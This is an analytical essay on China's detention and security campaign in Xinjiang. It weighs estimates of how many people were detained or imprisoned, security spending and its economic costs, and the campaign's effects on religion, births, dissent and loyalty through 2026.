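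China Law & Policy's *When Journalism Is not Journalism*, a reply to such criticism, overstates the case in arguing that the two estimates, satellite images and government documents all lead to the same number. Experts who studied images of one camp near Urumqi for the BBC thought it could hold anywhere from 11,000 to 130,000 people. Hotan county's order for 194,000 Chinese practice books in a single month shows the program was very large, but not how many people were in it.

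The police files provided much better evidence than the earlier estimates, which relied on what villagers remembered and on a table of totals that no one could check. The police spreadsheets name individuals and cover almost everyone in Konasheher, including 184,803 adults from ethnic minorities. Zenz's team wrote a program to search these records for signs of detention, such as a date, a camp's name or a prison sentence. It found at least one sign for 12.7 percent of these adults and at least two for 12.3 percent. The program makes some mistakes, and the figures include people in prisons and detention centers as well as camps. Konasheher's detention rate was also probably higher than the north's, because more than 90 percent of its residents are Uyghur.

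Zenz argued in ChinaFile in May 2022 that the files support his revised 2019 estimate of 900,000 to 1.8 million people, or 7.7 to 15.4 percent of adults from the targeted groups. He also cites a June 2018 speech in which Zhao Kezhi, then China's police minister, complained four times about "excess detentions" and said that Xi Jinping had ordered more space and staff. Together, this is good evidence for a total of around a million, counting prisons. The top of Zenz's range is less likely. At Konasheher's rate, the whole region would have detained about 1.5 million people, so a higher total would mean that the average county detained a larger share than Konasheher did or that many more people were detained after 2018.

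### The official account and the UN's assessment

In August 2018, Chinese representatives told the UN committee that there were no re-education centers. In October, Xinjiang passed legislation to authorize them, and Shohrat Zakir, the region's governor, described them as vocational training to protect people from extremism. China's embassy in London later told ICIJ's partners that trainees learned Mandarin, law and job skills, and that their personal freedom was "fully guaranteed." The embassy added that they could go home regularly and take leave to look after their children.

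The practice books and Sauytbay's account show that the camps did hold lessons, but detainees were not free to leave. Under the manual, they could leave only because of illness or "other special circumstances," and staff had to go with them. In his May 2017 speech, Chen praised the camps as humane because they had air-conditioning and daily meat, then said that detainees could not be let out because "problems" would follow.

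In December 2019, Zakir announced that all the trainees had graduated. This was partly true. Satellite images show that fences and watchtowers at three camps in Karakax had come down by June 2019. An Associated Press reporter who visited Xinjiang about two years after the announcement found that many camps appeared to be closed. On an official tour, he met a truck driver who said, while officials listened, that his time in a center had made him "more open-minded."

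The UN human rights office published an assessment on August 31, 2022, based on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people. The office could not confirm a total number of detainees, but it concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place in the centers at least from 2017 to 2019. It also said that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups might amount to international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment as disinformation. In August 2026 Human Rights Watch stated that the past decade's repression amounts to crimes against humanity.

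### From camps to prisons

Xinjiang's courts were busiest while the camps were filling, so the prisons did not simply replace the camps. Chinese Human Rights Defenders calculated from official data that Xinjiang, with less than 2 percent of China's population, had 21 percent of the country's arrests in 2017. Batke reports that arrests in Xinjiang rose more than 700 percent in a year, to nearly 228,000. Some of the people arrested had first been in a camp, while others went directly from a detention center to court.

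Officials had reasons to prefer prison for some camp detainees. Chen said in 2017 that even three or five years of re-education might not change them. Detainees in the camps could expect a decision on release after a year, but a court could sentence them to ten years or more.

Human Rights Watch (2022) found that Xinjiang prosecuted 540,826 people from 2017 to 2021. More than 99.9 percent of prosecutions in China end in a conviction. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned* gives a total of 578,645 prosecutions by the end of 2022. The authorities left the figure out of their next annual report.

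These totals include ordinary crimes and Han defendants, but comparing them with earlier arrests gives a rough idea of how many cases the crackdown added. Before it began, Xinjiang was arresting about 28,000 people a year, so five normal years might have produced around 140,000 cases, about 400,000 fewer than the actual number of prosecutions. Arrests and prosecutions are different measures, but that can't explain such a large gap. The two totals also imply about 38,000 prosecutions in 2022, which suggests that the surge was mostly over by then.

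The police files contain some of these cases. Tursun Kadir, an older man from Konasheher, received a 13-year sentence. The accusations in his file include growing a beard "under the influence of religious extremism." Police at first left a 21-year-old woman at home because she was nursing a baby. She later received a 16-year sentence for disturbing public order and "picking quarrels."

According to official figures cited by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, 87 percent of sentences in the region were for at least five years. Researchers quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs sentenced to cumulative 4.4 million years in prison* found that sentences averaged 8.8 years in 13,114 cases from leaked police documents and other records. They multiplied this average by 500,000 prisoners to get the total of 4.4 million years. This is risky because the known cases are not a random sample and many of the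 people prosecuted may have committed ordinary crimes.

Construction also points to long-term detention. The buildings at Karakax's main detention center roughly tripled in area between 2015 and 2018. In 2021, experts estimated that the detention space added across Xinjiang since 2016 could hold at least a million people, though satellite images cannot show how much of it was in use. The Associated Press reporter passed one huge facility on a country road and saw men in its guard towers.

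The Uyghur Human Rights Project estimates that one in 26 Uyghurs is in prison, which would be more than 400,000 people. *Life after prison?* (2026), by the Xinjiang Victims Database, a project that collects individual cases, puts the average term at nearly ten years and the number of prisons at almost 60. The project has found no mass pardons or releases. Someone who began a ten-year sentence in 2017 would not get out until 2027. Less is known about the prisons than about the camps. When Amnesty International published its findings in 2021, nobody sentenced to prison in Xinjiang since 2017 had spoken publicly about it.

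### The staff it took

Detention is mainly a form of coercion. It also makes people easier to observe and check, since the police always know where they are. Most of the work, however, was still done by people. The police files give the staff of two Konasheher camps in the summer and autumn of 2018:

| Camp | Regular police | Assistant police | Detainees | Detainees per officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
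| New training center | 54 | 280 | 3,722 | 11 |
| Industrial park | 46 | 284 | 4,528 | 14 |

Together, the camps had about one officer for every 12 detainees, not counting teachers, cooks and party officials. Zenz and Leibold's estimate of the police force works out to one officer for every 209 residents of Xinjiang, so each detainee in these camps took up about 17 times as much police labor as the average resident. At the same ratio, a million detainees would need about 80,000 officers, or 70 percent of the estimated force. Other camps may have had fewer officers per detainee. In Qira county, 31 percent of the assistant police worked in the camps. Xinjiang also borrowed officers from elsewhere in China, including 13 of the 54 regular police at the new training center.

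Moving detainees took even more people. On October 8, 2018, the industrial park camp planned to transfer 505 detainees to another site in the county. The plan assigned at least two escorts to each detainee, or more than 1,000 escorts, as well as armed police in vehicles and traffic police along the route. A detainee who needed to go to a hospital had to have four escorts, including one medical worker.

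The industrial park camp monitored detainees with cameras and with 446 informants among them, about one in ten. The surveillance also covered guards. In July 2018 Wang Ruilei, a 23-year-old officer in a watchtower at the new training center, ordered a Uyghur chicken dish and switched off the surveillance system so that it would not record the delivery. This set off an alert at the prefecture's command center, and Wang spent three days in confinement.

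## What the campaign cost

In February 2018 the Xinjiang government announced that it had spent 57.95 billion yuan (about $9 billion) on domestic security in 2017. It had spent 30.05 billion in 2016 and 5.45 billion in 2007. In Chinese budgets, domestic security covers police, courts, prosecutors, prisons and the armed police, though Beijing pays most of the armed police's costs directly. *China's Domestic Security Spending* (2018), an article by Zenz in the Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief, compares the figures with those of other provinces.

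| Area | Yuan per resident, 2016 | Yuan per resident, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tibet | 2,890 | 3,137 (estimate) |
| Xinjiang | 1,255 | 2,417 |
| Beijing | 1,651 | 2,191 |
| Average of all provinces and regions | 672 | 763 |

The average excludes the central government's own spending. Tibet's 2017 figure is an estimate because Tibet had stopped publishing its full security budget.

Part of the growth could have been catching up, because police in China's western regions were poorly funded in the early 2000s. Before 2009 Xinjiang spent barely more per person than the average province, and from 2014 to 2016 it spent about twice as much. But catching up can't explain 2017, when Xinjiang overtook Beijing and spent more than three times the average.

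Xinjiang still spent less per person than the United States, where Zenz puts the figure at about 3,220 yuan. But wages and equipment cost less in China, and after adjusting for prices he found that Xinjiang spent 32 percent more. The adjustment uses general price levels, not the price of policing, so the comparison is rough.

The People's Bank of China's *Xinjiang Financial Operations Report (2018)* puts the region's 2017 output at 1,092 billion yuan. Domestic security spending therefore equaled about 5.3 percent of output, compared with roughly 1.5 percent for China as a whole.

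### Buildings more than wages

Zenz's second article, *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* (China Brief, 2018), examines the final accounts for 2017. Most of the increase came from five budget items: "social stability management," detention centers, the justice system (which runs re-education as well as prisons) and two vague items labeled "other." Together they rose by nearly 20 billion yuan, or 213 percent.

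The 213 percent rise includes some spending on things other than construction. The five items covered 98.9 percent of security-related building in a sample of ten counties with large Muslim populations. In those counties, construction and other capital spending made up 71 percent of one "other" item and 67 percent of the second. If similar shares held for the whole increase, an extra 13 or 14 billion yuan went into buildings and equipment in a single year.

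The money went overwhelmingly to Muslim areas. In 2016 the ten counties spent 275 yuan per person on the five items, and four counties with smaller Muslim populations spent 272. In 2017 the first group spent 1,191 yuan and the second 349. Fourteen counties is a small sample, but the gap is large.

Spending on prisons doubled, and spending on detention centers in counties with many minority residents quadrupled, while spending on prosecutors barely rose and spending on courts fell. Zenz took this as a sign that few detainees had received a formal trial. But arrests and prosecutions surged, so the courts must have handled far more cases with less money. Many people did get a trial, though probably a very short one.

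The accounts also fit badly with the government's description of the camps as vocational schools. Xinjiang spent less on vocational education in 2017 than in 2016. Nine of the sampled counties spent a total of 106.8 million yuan on it, of which only 4.7 million went to construction.

Wages explain little of the increase. The main budget line for police pay and benefits grew only slightly, although some of the new staff may have been paid from other budget lines. In Chen's first year the region advertised about 86,000 jobs for assistant police. If it filled three-quarters of them at the average pay of 4,700 yuan a month, their wages would have cost about 3.6 billion yuan a year, or 6 percent of the 2017 security budget. Unlike the cost of building camps, however, wages recur every year.

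### What the budget left out

The biggest omission is the paramilitary People's Armed Police. The regional government spent only 1.5 billion yuan on it in 2016, and much of that was for firefighting, then one of its duties. In Kashgar city, firefighting took 98 percent of local spending on the force. Beijing paid for nearly all the troops who did security work. In China Brief's *Corralling the People's Armed Police* (2018), Zenz estimates that these troops cost the central government 10 to 20 billion yuan in 2016. The range is wide because he had to guess how many were in Xinjiang, and he put the number between 80,000 and 160,000.

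The security budget also leaves out the time officials spent staying in people's homes, which on paper equaled 130,000 full-time jobs. Zenz estimates, based on average public-sector pay, that employing one member of the armed police in Xinjiang costs about 76,500 yuan a year. At that rate, the officials' time was worth about 10 billion yuan a year. Their usual employers, such as hospitals, schools and state companies, kept paying them, so the expense was counted as part of those employers' running costs.

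Adding both to the 2017 budget gives 78 to 88 billion yuan, or 7 to 8 percent of Xinjiang's output. That is 3,200 to 3,700 yuan per resident. The estimate is rough and combines figures from 2016, 2017 and 2018, but the true cost was probably higher because it leaves out several other expenses.

Zenz writes that China's security totals leave out billions of dollars for surveillance equipment and for urban management projects with a security purpose. Some of the money for building camps also came from other budgets. Ruoqiang county spent 6 million yuan on re-education buildings from its budget for "urban/rural community affairs." It later removed the figures from its website, but Zenz had saved a copy. Businesses probably bore some of the cost. Malls, gas stations and gated communities had to check IDs, but government accounts do not show how much their owners paid for the equipment and guards.

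Researchers disagree about whether the published category includes spending by the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. Some treat all of it as outside the category, but Zenz found an entry of 696 million yuan for state security in Xinjiang's 2016 accounts. Both could be partly right if that entry covers the agency's regional offices but not the operations that Beijing runs directly. The entry is about 2 percent of the region's security budget, so it makes little difference to the total.

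### Spending after 2017

Much of the 2017 money went into buildings, so spending might have fallen once they were finished. But Xi was still backing more detention space in 2018, according to the police minister's speech that Zenz analyzed.

In 2022, Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang spent on average about 1,840 yuan more per person on domestic security than the rest of the country, or just over three times as much. That works out to roughly 2,700 yuan per person. The simple average for the same three places in 2017 was about 2,580 yuan, so together they had not cut back, at least before adjusting for inflation.

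Xinjiang was probably still spending well above its 2016 level of 1,255 yuan per person in 2022, even though many checkpoints had gone by then. It could have reduced its spending while Beijing and Tibet increased theirs. But if it had returned to its 2016 level, those two would have needed to raise their combined spending per person by nearly 30 percent in five years to bring the three regions' average up to its 2022 level, while security spending across China rose by only 16 percent.

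The region's recent reports give less detail about security spending. The Xinjiang Department of Finance's *Report on the 2025 Budget and the Draft 2026 Budget* (2026) lists ten areas of spending, from education to transport, which account for 503 billion of the 661.8 billion yuan that Xinjiang spent in 2025. Public security is not one of them, so it must be part of the other 159 billion, along with general administration, housing and interest payments. If security spending had stayed at its 2017 level in yuan, it would have been about 9 percent of the 2025 total.

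The department writes that "social stability" is among the areas where spending needs are more likely to grow than shrink. It gives the same warning about the cost of contract staff, a group that would include assistant police but also many other workers. The regional police headquarters' accounts are of little help. The Xinjiang Public Security Department's *2025年度部门决算公开说明* shows an income of 1.58 billion yuan for the headquarters, but counties and prefectures do most of the region's policing, and the headquarters declines to publish even a description of its functions.

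Officials are more open about cultural spending. In 2025 Xinjiang devoted 19.2 billion yuan to Mandarin education, the arts, heritage and related work under the slogan of "nourishing Xinjiang with culture." That is equal to a third of the 2017 security budget. Much of it would have gone to ordinary schools and museums, but if the campaign aimed to remake a people, as Leibold argues, some of it should be counted in the campaign's cost.

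China as a whole did not match Xinjiang's jump in security spending. National spending on domestic security doubled from 711 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, but other government spending grew just as fast, so security's share of the total went from 5.6 percent to 5.5 percent. Security spending leveled off between 2018 and 2021, partly because Beijing moved firefighters and some other units into a new emergency ministry outside the category. Adding back the 68.5 billion yuan that ministry spent in 2022 would raise security's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

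### Who paid

Xinjiang's counties and prefectures accounted for most of the 2017 increase. Their security spending rose 108 percent, while the regional government's rose 38 percent. But these local governments could not have raised the money themselves. According to *On the Execution of Hotan City's 2018 Budget*, the city collected about 1 billion yuan that year, including proceeds from land sales, and spent 5.85 billion.

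The region as a whole depends on Beijing in the same way. In 2025 it raised 266.3 billion yuan and received 398.9 billion from the central government, according to the Xinjiang Department of Finance's *Report on the 2025 Final Accounts* (2026). CGTN's *Graphics* (2025) puts the population at 26.23 million, so the central government's contribution was about 15,200 yuan per resident, six times what Xinjiang spent per person on security in 2017. Xinhua's *Big support funds for Xinjiang's development in 2018* (2019) reports that 19 other provinces and cities gave the region about 16 billion yuan in 2018 to reduce poverty and improve people's lives.

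Little of this money is officially for security, but it pays for schools, pensions and roads that Xinjiang would otherwise have to fund from its own taxes. The rest of China can afford to support a region with less than 2 percent of the country's people, but no one could do the same for all of China.

Across China, provincial and local governments paid 83 percent of domestic security spending in 2012 and 86 percent in 2022. Many of them are now short of money. National government revenue fell by 1.7 percent in 2025 while spending rose by 1 percent, according to People's Daily (2026). Senior leaders seem worried that some police forces are making up the difference by seizing property and inventing or inflating fines. In spring 2025 China's top prosecutors began a campaign against "profit-seeking law enforcement," including "deep sea fishing," in which police go after businesses in other jurisdictions.

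Xinjiang's own revenue grew by an average of 12.5 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, the fastest rate in the country. The region's Department of Finance calls this a direct result of stability, but its more detailed explanations mention other causes. In 2025 non-tax revenue grew twice as fast as tax revenue, mainly because the government sold or leased state-owned resources and assets. The department's *Report on the 2024 Draft Final Accounts* (2025) lists mining rights and a sharp rise in fines and confiscations as the main reasons in 2024.

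Fines and confiscations grew again in the first half of 2026. The Xinjiang Department of Finance's *Report on Budget Execution in the First Half of 2026* (2026) attributes this to courts, anti-corruption investigators and land regulators, so it is not evidence that Xinjiang's police were using fines and confiscations to raise money. But local finances were under strain. Land sales in Urumqi had collapsed, and officials were setting up special accounts so that counties could pay for wages and basic services. Wages alone took 104 billion yuan in six months, nearly a third of general spending.

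The region's debt reached 1.28 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, up from 1.09 trillion a year earlier. Interest came to 34.5 billion yuan, more than Xinjiang had spent on domestic security in 2016. New borrowing in 2025 mostly paid for things like industrial parks, transport, farming and housing, so the campaign is not the main reason for the debt. But the interest leaves less money for everything else, including the police.

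### The wider economy

The largest indirect cost was probably the work that detainees would otherwise have done. If a million people were locked up for a year, and each would have earned the average income per person in Kashgar prefecture, 11,273 yuan, the loss was about 11 billion yuan. If each would have produced as much as the average resident of Xinjiang, it was about 45 billion. That range is 1 to 4 percent of the region's output in 2017. The first estimate is probably too low because Kashgar's average includes children and others who earn nothing, and the second is probably too high because so many detainees were farmers from the poor south.

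The evidence on closed businesses is weaker. Zenz and Leibold blamed the security measures for driving companies out of business, but the job figures they cited were for 2014 and 2015, before Chen arrived. Checkpoints at the door must still have driven some customers away from shops and restaurants. Hotan's land sales fell by 71 percent in 2018, which might reflect a local slump, though land sales often swing sharply from year to year.

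Accounts of Han residents leaving are also hard to quantify. China's census counted 10.9 million Han in Xinjiang in 2020, about 2.2 million more than in 2010. Some may well have left after 2016 because of the checks or the long postings to villages, but there was no net exodus over the decade.

Foreign sanctions came later. Since June 2022 the United States has barred all goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that forced labor played no part. Even so, the region's foreign trade passed 350 billion yuan in 2023, a record, according to the People's Bank of China's *Xinjiang Financial Operations Report (2024)*. The sanctions may still have cut orders, but the loss would mostly show up in other provinces' exports, because Xinjiang grows 91 percent of China's cotton and factories elsewhere turn much of it into cloth and clothing.

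If lower demand pushes cotton prices down, Beijing protects farmers with a subsidy that covers the difference when the market price is below a target. In 2024 the subsidy fell by 13.75 billion yuan, which the Department of Finance attributes largely to a rise in cotton prices in 2023. If sanctions pushed prices down, the effect did not last or other buyers made up for it.

Official growth figures are the best argument that the campaign did little economic damage. Xinjiang's economy grew by 7.6 percent in 2017, faster than China as a whole, and tourist numbers and spending set records. It grew by 6.8 percent in 2023, and Xinjiang Today gives the target for 2026 as 5.5 to 6 percent. The officials who produce these numbers have an interest in good results, but the tourism record is believable because most visitors to Xinjiang come from the rest of China, and Han travelers could usually walk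 past the checkpoints that stopped Uyghurs.

The growth figure for 2017 could mask economic damage from the campaign, because spending on camps and guards adds to output just as spending on factories and teachers does. Investment grew by 20 percent that year. The extra 28 billion yuan for domestic security equaled about 2.6 percent of output, so it could account for as much as a third of the year's growth, though some of the money went to suppliers in other provinces. At Kashgar's average income, losing a million people's work for a year would have offset less than half of the extra spending.

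## What the campaign achieved, and what changed after 2019

The government defends this spending mainly by saying that the violence stopped. Chinese officials say Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since December 2016, and state media still repeat the claim in vaguer terms. Finneran's *A look at Xinjiang today* (2026), which describes an official tour for foreign visitors, says there has been none for "many years." Besides ending attacks, the authorities may have wanted to prevent organized dissent, to change how Turkic Muslims worshipped and raised families, or to win their loyalty. They came much closer to some of these aims than to others.

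### Attacks

The knife attack near Hotan in February 2017 contradicts the official claim, unless the government does not count it as terrorism.

Outsiders can't check whether there have been others. Researchers have lost nearly all access to the region, according to Timothy Grose, a professor of China studies cited in Li's *Xi celebrates in Xinjiang amid surveillance and repression* (2025), an article for the German broadcaster DW. Even before 2016, accounts of the same attack could differ widely, as with the coal mine, where the reported death toll was either 16 or 50. The authorities might well be able to hide a stabbing in a village, though they could hardly hide a bombing in central Urumqi from tourists with phones.

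If there really have been no attacks since early 2017, luck is an unlikely explanation, though it cannot be ruled out. The government's own list has about one deadly incident a year for 2015 and 2016. If attacks had continued at random at that rate, the chance of none in 2017 and 2018 would have been about 1 in 7, so those two years without attacks proved little. The chance of none in ten years would be about 1 in 22,000. But deaths had been falling since 2014, and the rate of attacks might have kept falling without Chen Quanguo's measures. At one attack every five years, the chance of none in a decade would again be about 1 in 7.

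The campaign probably prevented some attacks, but nobody can tell which measures did so, because the authorities started nearly all of them at once. Within about a year, they took away passports, put police on street corners, searched phones and opened the camps. Later, the pandemic closed the borders. Taking passports might have been the main thing that cut people off from militants abroad, and it did a tiny fraction of the harm that the camps did. If the authorities had started each measure in different counties at different times, researchers could have compared the results.

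The campaign looks badly out of proportion even on a generous estimate of the deaths it prevented. Suppose it prevented about 120 deaths a year, as many as the attacks on the government's list caused in 2014. That would be 1,200 deaths in ten years. The authorities detained roughly a million people, or more than 800 for each death prevented.

### Organized dissent

To organize, people need leaders they trust and chances to talk in private. The authorities locked up many of the leaders. Human Rights Watch (2026) names prisoners including the anthropologist Rahile Dawut and Yalqun Rozi, who edited Uyghur textbooks. The Uyghur Human Rights Project has recorded more than 1,500 cases of imams and other religious figures who were detained or disappeared, according to ABC's *After years of brutal repression*, the Australian broadcaster's report from a government-run tour in 2023.

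Fear did much to stop private conversation. When an Associated Press reporter visiting in 2021 told a bicycle seller that he was a foreigner, the seller started calling the police. A shop cashier chatted with the reporter about falling sales. The men following him then visited her, and when he came back she pushed past him and ran out of the store. ABC's journalists found a souvenir vendor who said he had spent seven months in a camp. As soon as the interview began, a stranger with a camera came over and filmed every answer.

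The pressure reaches Uyghurs abroad. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2026) reports that officials interrogate Uyghur Australians who visit Xinjiang and press them to collect information on other Uyghurs in Australia. Some exiles avoid activism because they hope to see their families again. Others still speak out, including Aziz Isa Elkun, a poet in London who told Li that the police keep harassing his mother in Xinjiang.

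This is the aim the campaign came closest to achieving. It concerns what people do, whether or not they have changed their minds. None of the visitors, leaked files or exiles describes an organized Uyghur opposition still working inside the region.

### Religion

Public religious life has shrunk sharply. At the Id Kah Mosque in Kashgar, which can hold 5,000 worshippers, ABC's journalists saw a few dozen people come to pray, none of them under 50. The journalists could not find anyone who knew where to buy a Quran. A Belarusian cultural expert who uses the name Ivan Petrov visited Xinjiang in 2019 and 2023. He recalls in Global Voices' *How China is trying to turn Xinjiang from concentration camp into tourist paradise* that by 2019 young and middle-aged men were all clean-shaven and women no longer wore religious headscarves.

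During a week in Xinjiang in autumn 2023, Patrik Meyer saw no women in hijabs and very few men going to prayers, all of them older. In *Cultural Genocide?* (Fair Observer, 2024), he writes that voluntary change can hardly explain this. He is the most persuasive witness because he also argues that Western media grossly exaggerate both the policing and the restrictions on the Uyghur language.

The authorities also changed places of worship. Satellite images in OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office's assessment, show that the buildings of the Imam Asim shrine, a former pilgrimage site near Hotan, had gone by December 2017. Several groups of researchers believe that many mosques have also been demolished. The UN office could not firmly establish how many, and the government says it was rebuilding unsafe ones.

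Witnesses disagree more about language. In 2019 Petrov met many taxi drivers and restaurant owners who spoke no Chinese, but in 2023 all the ones he met were fluent, and he heard children speaking Mandarin to one another. Meyer, who also visited in 2023, heard mostly Uyghur and met two people in their thirties who could not hold a conversation in Mandarin. Both men could be right about the people they met. The larger change is probably in the schools. A 2017 directive in Hotan county ordered Mandarin teaching from preschool onward, with full coverage by 2020. The government says minority languages are still compulsory subjects up to eighth grade.

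### Births

The largest measured change is the fall in births. China's statistical yearbook, as summarized in CCAS's *CHINA-XINJIANG*, gives Xinjiang 15.88 births per 1,000 people in 2017 and 8.14 in 2019, a drop of 48.7 percent. In a region of about 25 million people, that is a fall from roughly 400,000 births a year to 200,000. South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says* reports that the UN office found the same drop, but this is not independent confirmation if the UN also used official statistics.

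The fall in the birth rate was concentrated among minorities. Nathan Ruser and James Leibold compared counties for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and found that the birth rate fell by an average of 56.5 percent in those where at least 90 percent of people were not Han, according to the Irish Times' *Xinjiang births plummeted after crackdown on Uyghurs, report says*. The birth rate rose sharply in the mainly Han districts of Urumqi, according to Global News. About half of the region's 106 county-level units had not published birth rates for 2019 when the study came out, according to Egypt Independent, so the county comparison is less complete than the regional figure.

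Most of the drop came from enforcement. China had long allowed minorities more children than Han couples, but in April 2017 Xinjiang began a campaign against "illegal births." Officials had quotas for lowering birth rates and faced punishment if they missed them. One mainly Uyghur county had a target below South Korea's birth rate, the lowest in the world. Doctors in Xinjiang inserted just over 200,000 intrauterine devices (IUDs) in 2014 and nearly 330,000 in 2018, according to an Associated Press investigation summarized by CCAS. Zenz's (2020) study of birth control in Xinjiang includes a county checklist for inspecting women's IUDs every three months and describes internment as a punishment for having too many children. This fits the Karakax List, where breaking the birth rules was the most common reason for detention.

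One widely repeated number from this research is misleading. Radio Free Asia's *Forced Population Controls Targeting Uyghurs in Xinjiang Likely Amount to Genocide* says that 80 percent of all new IUD placements in China in 2018 took place in Xinjiang, which would mean that doctors in the whole country inserted only about 410,000. The figure makes sense only as insertions minus removals, because women elsewhere were having their IUDs taken out. The article's stronger finding is that by 2019 the authorities planned to sterilize or fit IUDs in at least 80 percent of women of childbearing age in the rural parts of four southern prefectures.

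Detention also kept couples apart, but this accounts for less of the fall in births. In Konasheher, about 12 percent of minority adults were in some form of detention. If nine out of ten were men, as on the Karakax List, roughly 22 percent of the county's minority men were detained. That might reduce births by a fifth or a quarter, or somewhat more if police mostly took men of an age to have children, but still by much less than 56.5 percent.

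The Chinese government says it never targeted any minority and that the Uyghur population grew by 25 percent from 2010 to 2018, as Liu and Wong report in the South China Morning Post. Nearly all of that growth came before the campaign, so it is weak evidence of what happened afterward. The government also attributes the fall in births to health and economic policy, according to SBS. Rising incomes and better schooling do lower birth rates, but usually over decades. They can't easily explain why births halved in two years in Uyghur counties and rose in Han parts of Urumqi.

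The Xinjiang Victims Database estimated in July 2026 that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because of detention. Some went to state orphanages. Human Rights Watch says it is unclear what has happened to these children since.

These changes in family life took a great deal of labor, and software could have done little of it. Doctors fitted the IUDs, local officials checked them, and someone had to look after the children.

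### Loyalty

In a village in 2021, an Associated Press reporter met a drunk Uyghur man who was shouting that things were great now and that people could drink as they wanted. Nearby, a Han official was telling the other villagers to say they didn't know anything. The Uyghur man may have meant it, but there was no way to know, because someone who hated the government would have had good reason to say the same.

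The more harshly a government punishes disobedience, the less it learns about people's loyalty from seeing them obey. Suppose half the people in a village are loyal, and 99 percent of the loyal attend the weekly flag-raising. If staying away could lead to a camp, perhaps 95 percent of the disloyal attend too. An official who sees a villager at the ceremony can then raise his estimate that the villager is loyal only from 50 to 51 percent. If there were no punishment and only 20 percent of the disloyal came, seeing the villager there would raise the estimate to 83 percent.

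Some people, when they felt safe enough to talk, have said that what they do differs from what they believe. A visitor who wrote for ChinaFile found 12 mosques empty during the crackdown. At one of them, a man led the visitor into an alley and explained that everyone wanted to go in but would end up in prison if they did, because the police checked ID cards. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *This Is What A 21st-Century Police State Really Looks Like*, a reposted news report from 2017, describes relatives in Xinjiang who said on a video call that all was well and then held up a handwritten sign about passports, which someone monitoring only the sound would have missed.

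Information also still leaks out of the region, including from its prisons. People inside the region passed on the Aksu list, and on November 6, 2026, Radio Free Asia reported that Rahile Omer, a 23-year-old Uyghur woman, had died in a women's prison while serving a 12-year sentence. Police had held her since she was 14, according to Human Rights Watch's *Reported Death of Uyghur Woman Detained Since Age 14* (2026). Such cases show that some people still take large risks to get information out, but not how many others would like to.

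The government's travel rules are better evidence of how loyal it thinks Uyghurs are. Officials began taking Uyghurs' passports in 2016 and have since returned some. Radio Free Asia's *China restricts travel for Uyghurs with onerous requirements* (2025) summarizes a Human Rights Watch study based on interviews with 23 Uyghurs abroad. Applicants have to explain the purpose of their trip and provide an invitation from the relative they want to visit. Usually only one member of a family may go at a time, and the others are leverage to make the traveler return. Some applicants also need a guarantor, often an official. Travelers may stay abroad for a few days to several months. When they return, officials take the passport back and question them about whom they met. Business travelers can go to Kazakhstan but not to Turkey.

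Uyghurs who live abroad face similar checks if they want to visit Xinjiang. Since spring 2024 the authorities have admitted some who have not criticized the government. Even those with foreign passports need approval from the local police and a neighborhood committee, and some have to stay in hotels instead of with their families. Others join official tours, where they have to speak Mandarin and read out scripts praising the party.

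Other people can now cross the border much more easily. Xinhua's *Xinjiang records surging entry-exit trips in first half of year* (2026) reports more than 2.4 million crossings in six months, a third more than a year earlier, and quotes a tourist from Harbin who found driving to Kazakhstan extremely convenient. If the government had won the Uyghurs' loyalty, it would have little reason to keep their relatives behind as security. Some of this may be official caution that no longer serves a purpose, but after ten years the authorities still don't seem to trust the people they re-educated.

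### The checkpoints disappear

If machines had become able to do the work of the street police, the state could have taken the police off the streets without losing control. Many of them did leave, and visitors after 2019 saw something very different from Petrov's description of that year. That description still matches the system at its height, with a police station at every intersection, armored vehicles driving slowly between them, and officers in groups of three stopping young men to check their phones.

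| Visit | Source | What had gone | What was still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Associated Press | Nearly all the razor wire, the armored vehicles, many checkpoints, police stations and cameras | Minders, and new prisons with guard towers |
| 2023 | ABC | Many police checkpoints | Face-recognition cameras |
| 2023 | Global Voices (Petrov) | Checkpoints between cities, face scanners at parks and markets | Police questions at one railway station, a man in plain clothes following him |
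| Autumn 2023 | Fair Observer (Meyer) | All checkpoints and paramilitary patrols he had seen in 2016 | A police van and a few traffic police cars |

Visible security eased gradually. The New York Times had earlier reported that about 10,000 checkpoints in Urumqi made more than six million identifications in a single day, nearly two for every resident. In May 2021, Reuters journalists in Kashgar still saw about a dozen police with shields and batons come out of the alleys for a shift change while musicians played for tourists. In 2023, Meyer spent a week in Kashgar, Aksu, Kucha and Urumqi and saw no one have their ID checked.

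These visitors saw only part of the region. Meyer's trip was mostly supervised and ABC's was a government tour, though ABC's journalists could walk around Urumqi alone past midnight. Both spent much of their time in cities, and the Associated Press found control even tighter deep in the countryside. A Han woman in the suburbs of Kashgar told the AP team that most Uyghurs weren't allowed to go far from home. If she was right, restrictions on movement remained even after many of the checkpoints that used to enforce them were gone.

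Independent travel has become easier, at least for foreigners. In 2019 police would not let Petrov leave the railway station in Yarkand, a mainly Uyghur town in the south. In September 2026 the blogger Gabriel traveled alone by train through Kashgar, Yarkand, Khargilik and Hotan, a trip he describes in *"Seeing for myself" in Xinjiang* (2026). He warns that a short trip can reveal only so much in such a controlled place. He also writes that the government has been running more tours for foreign influencers in response to criticism of its new law on ethnic unity.

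That law suggests that the authorities have not given up their aims. Human Rights Watch says it formalizes existing policies against minority rights. On a visit in September 2025, Xi Jinping called for "every possible effort to uphold social stability." Hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims are still in prison, and a Financial Times analysis in May 2026 found that Xinjiang appears to have more prison space per person than anywhere else in the world.

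### Cameras, fear or tourism

ABC reported that a vast network of face-recognition cameras had replaced the checkpoints. The anthropologist Darren Byler told Li in 2025 that checkpoints had become less intrusive, but that the authorities still used face and license plate recognition and tracked what people did on their phones and computers. In his view, the government more or less knows where every resident is at all times. Police have also kept buying equipment.

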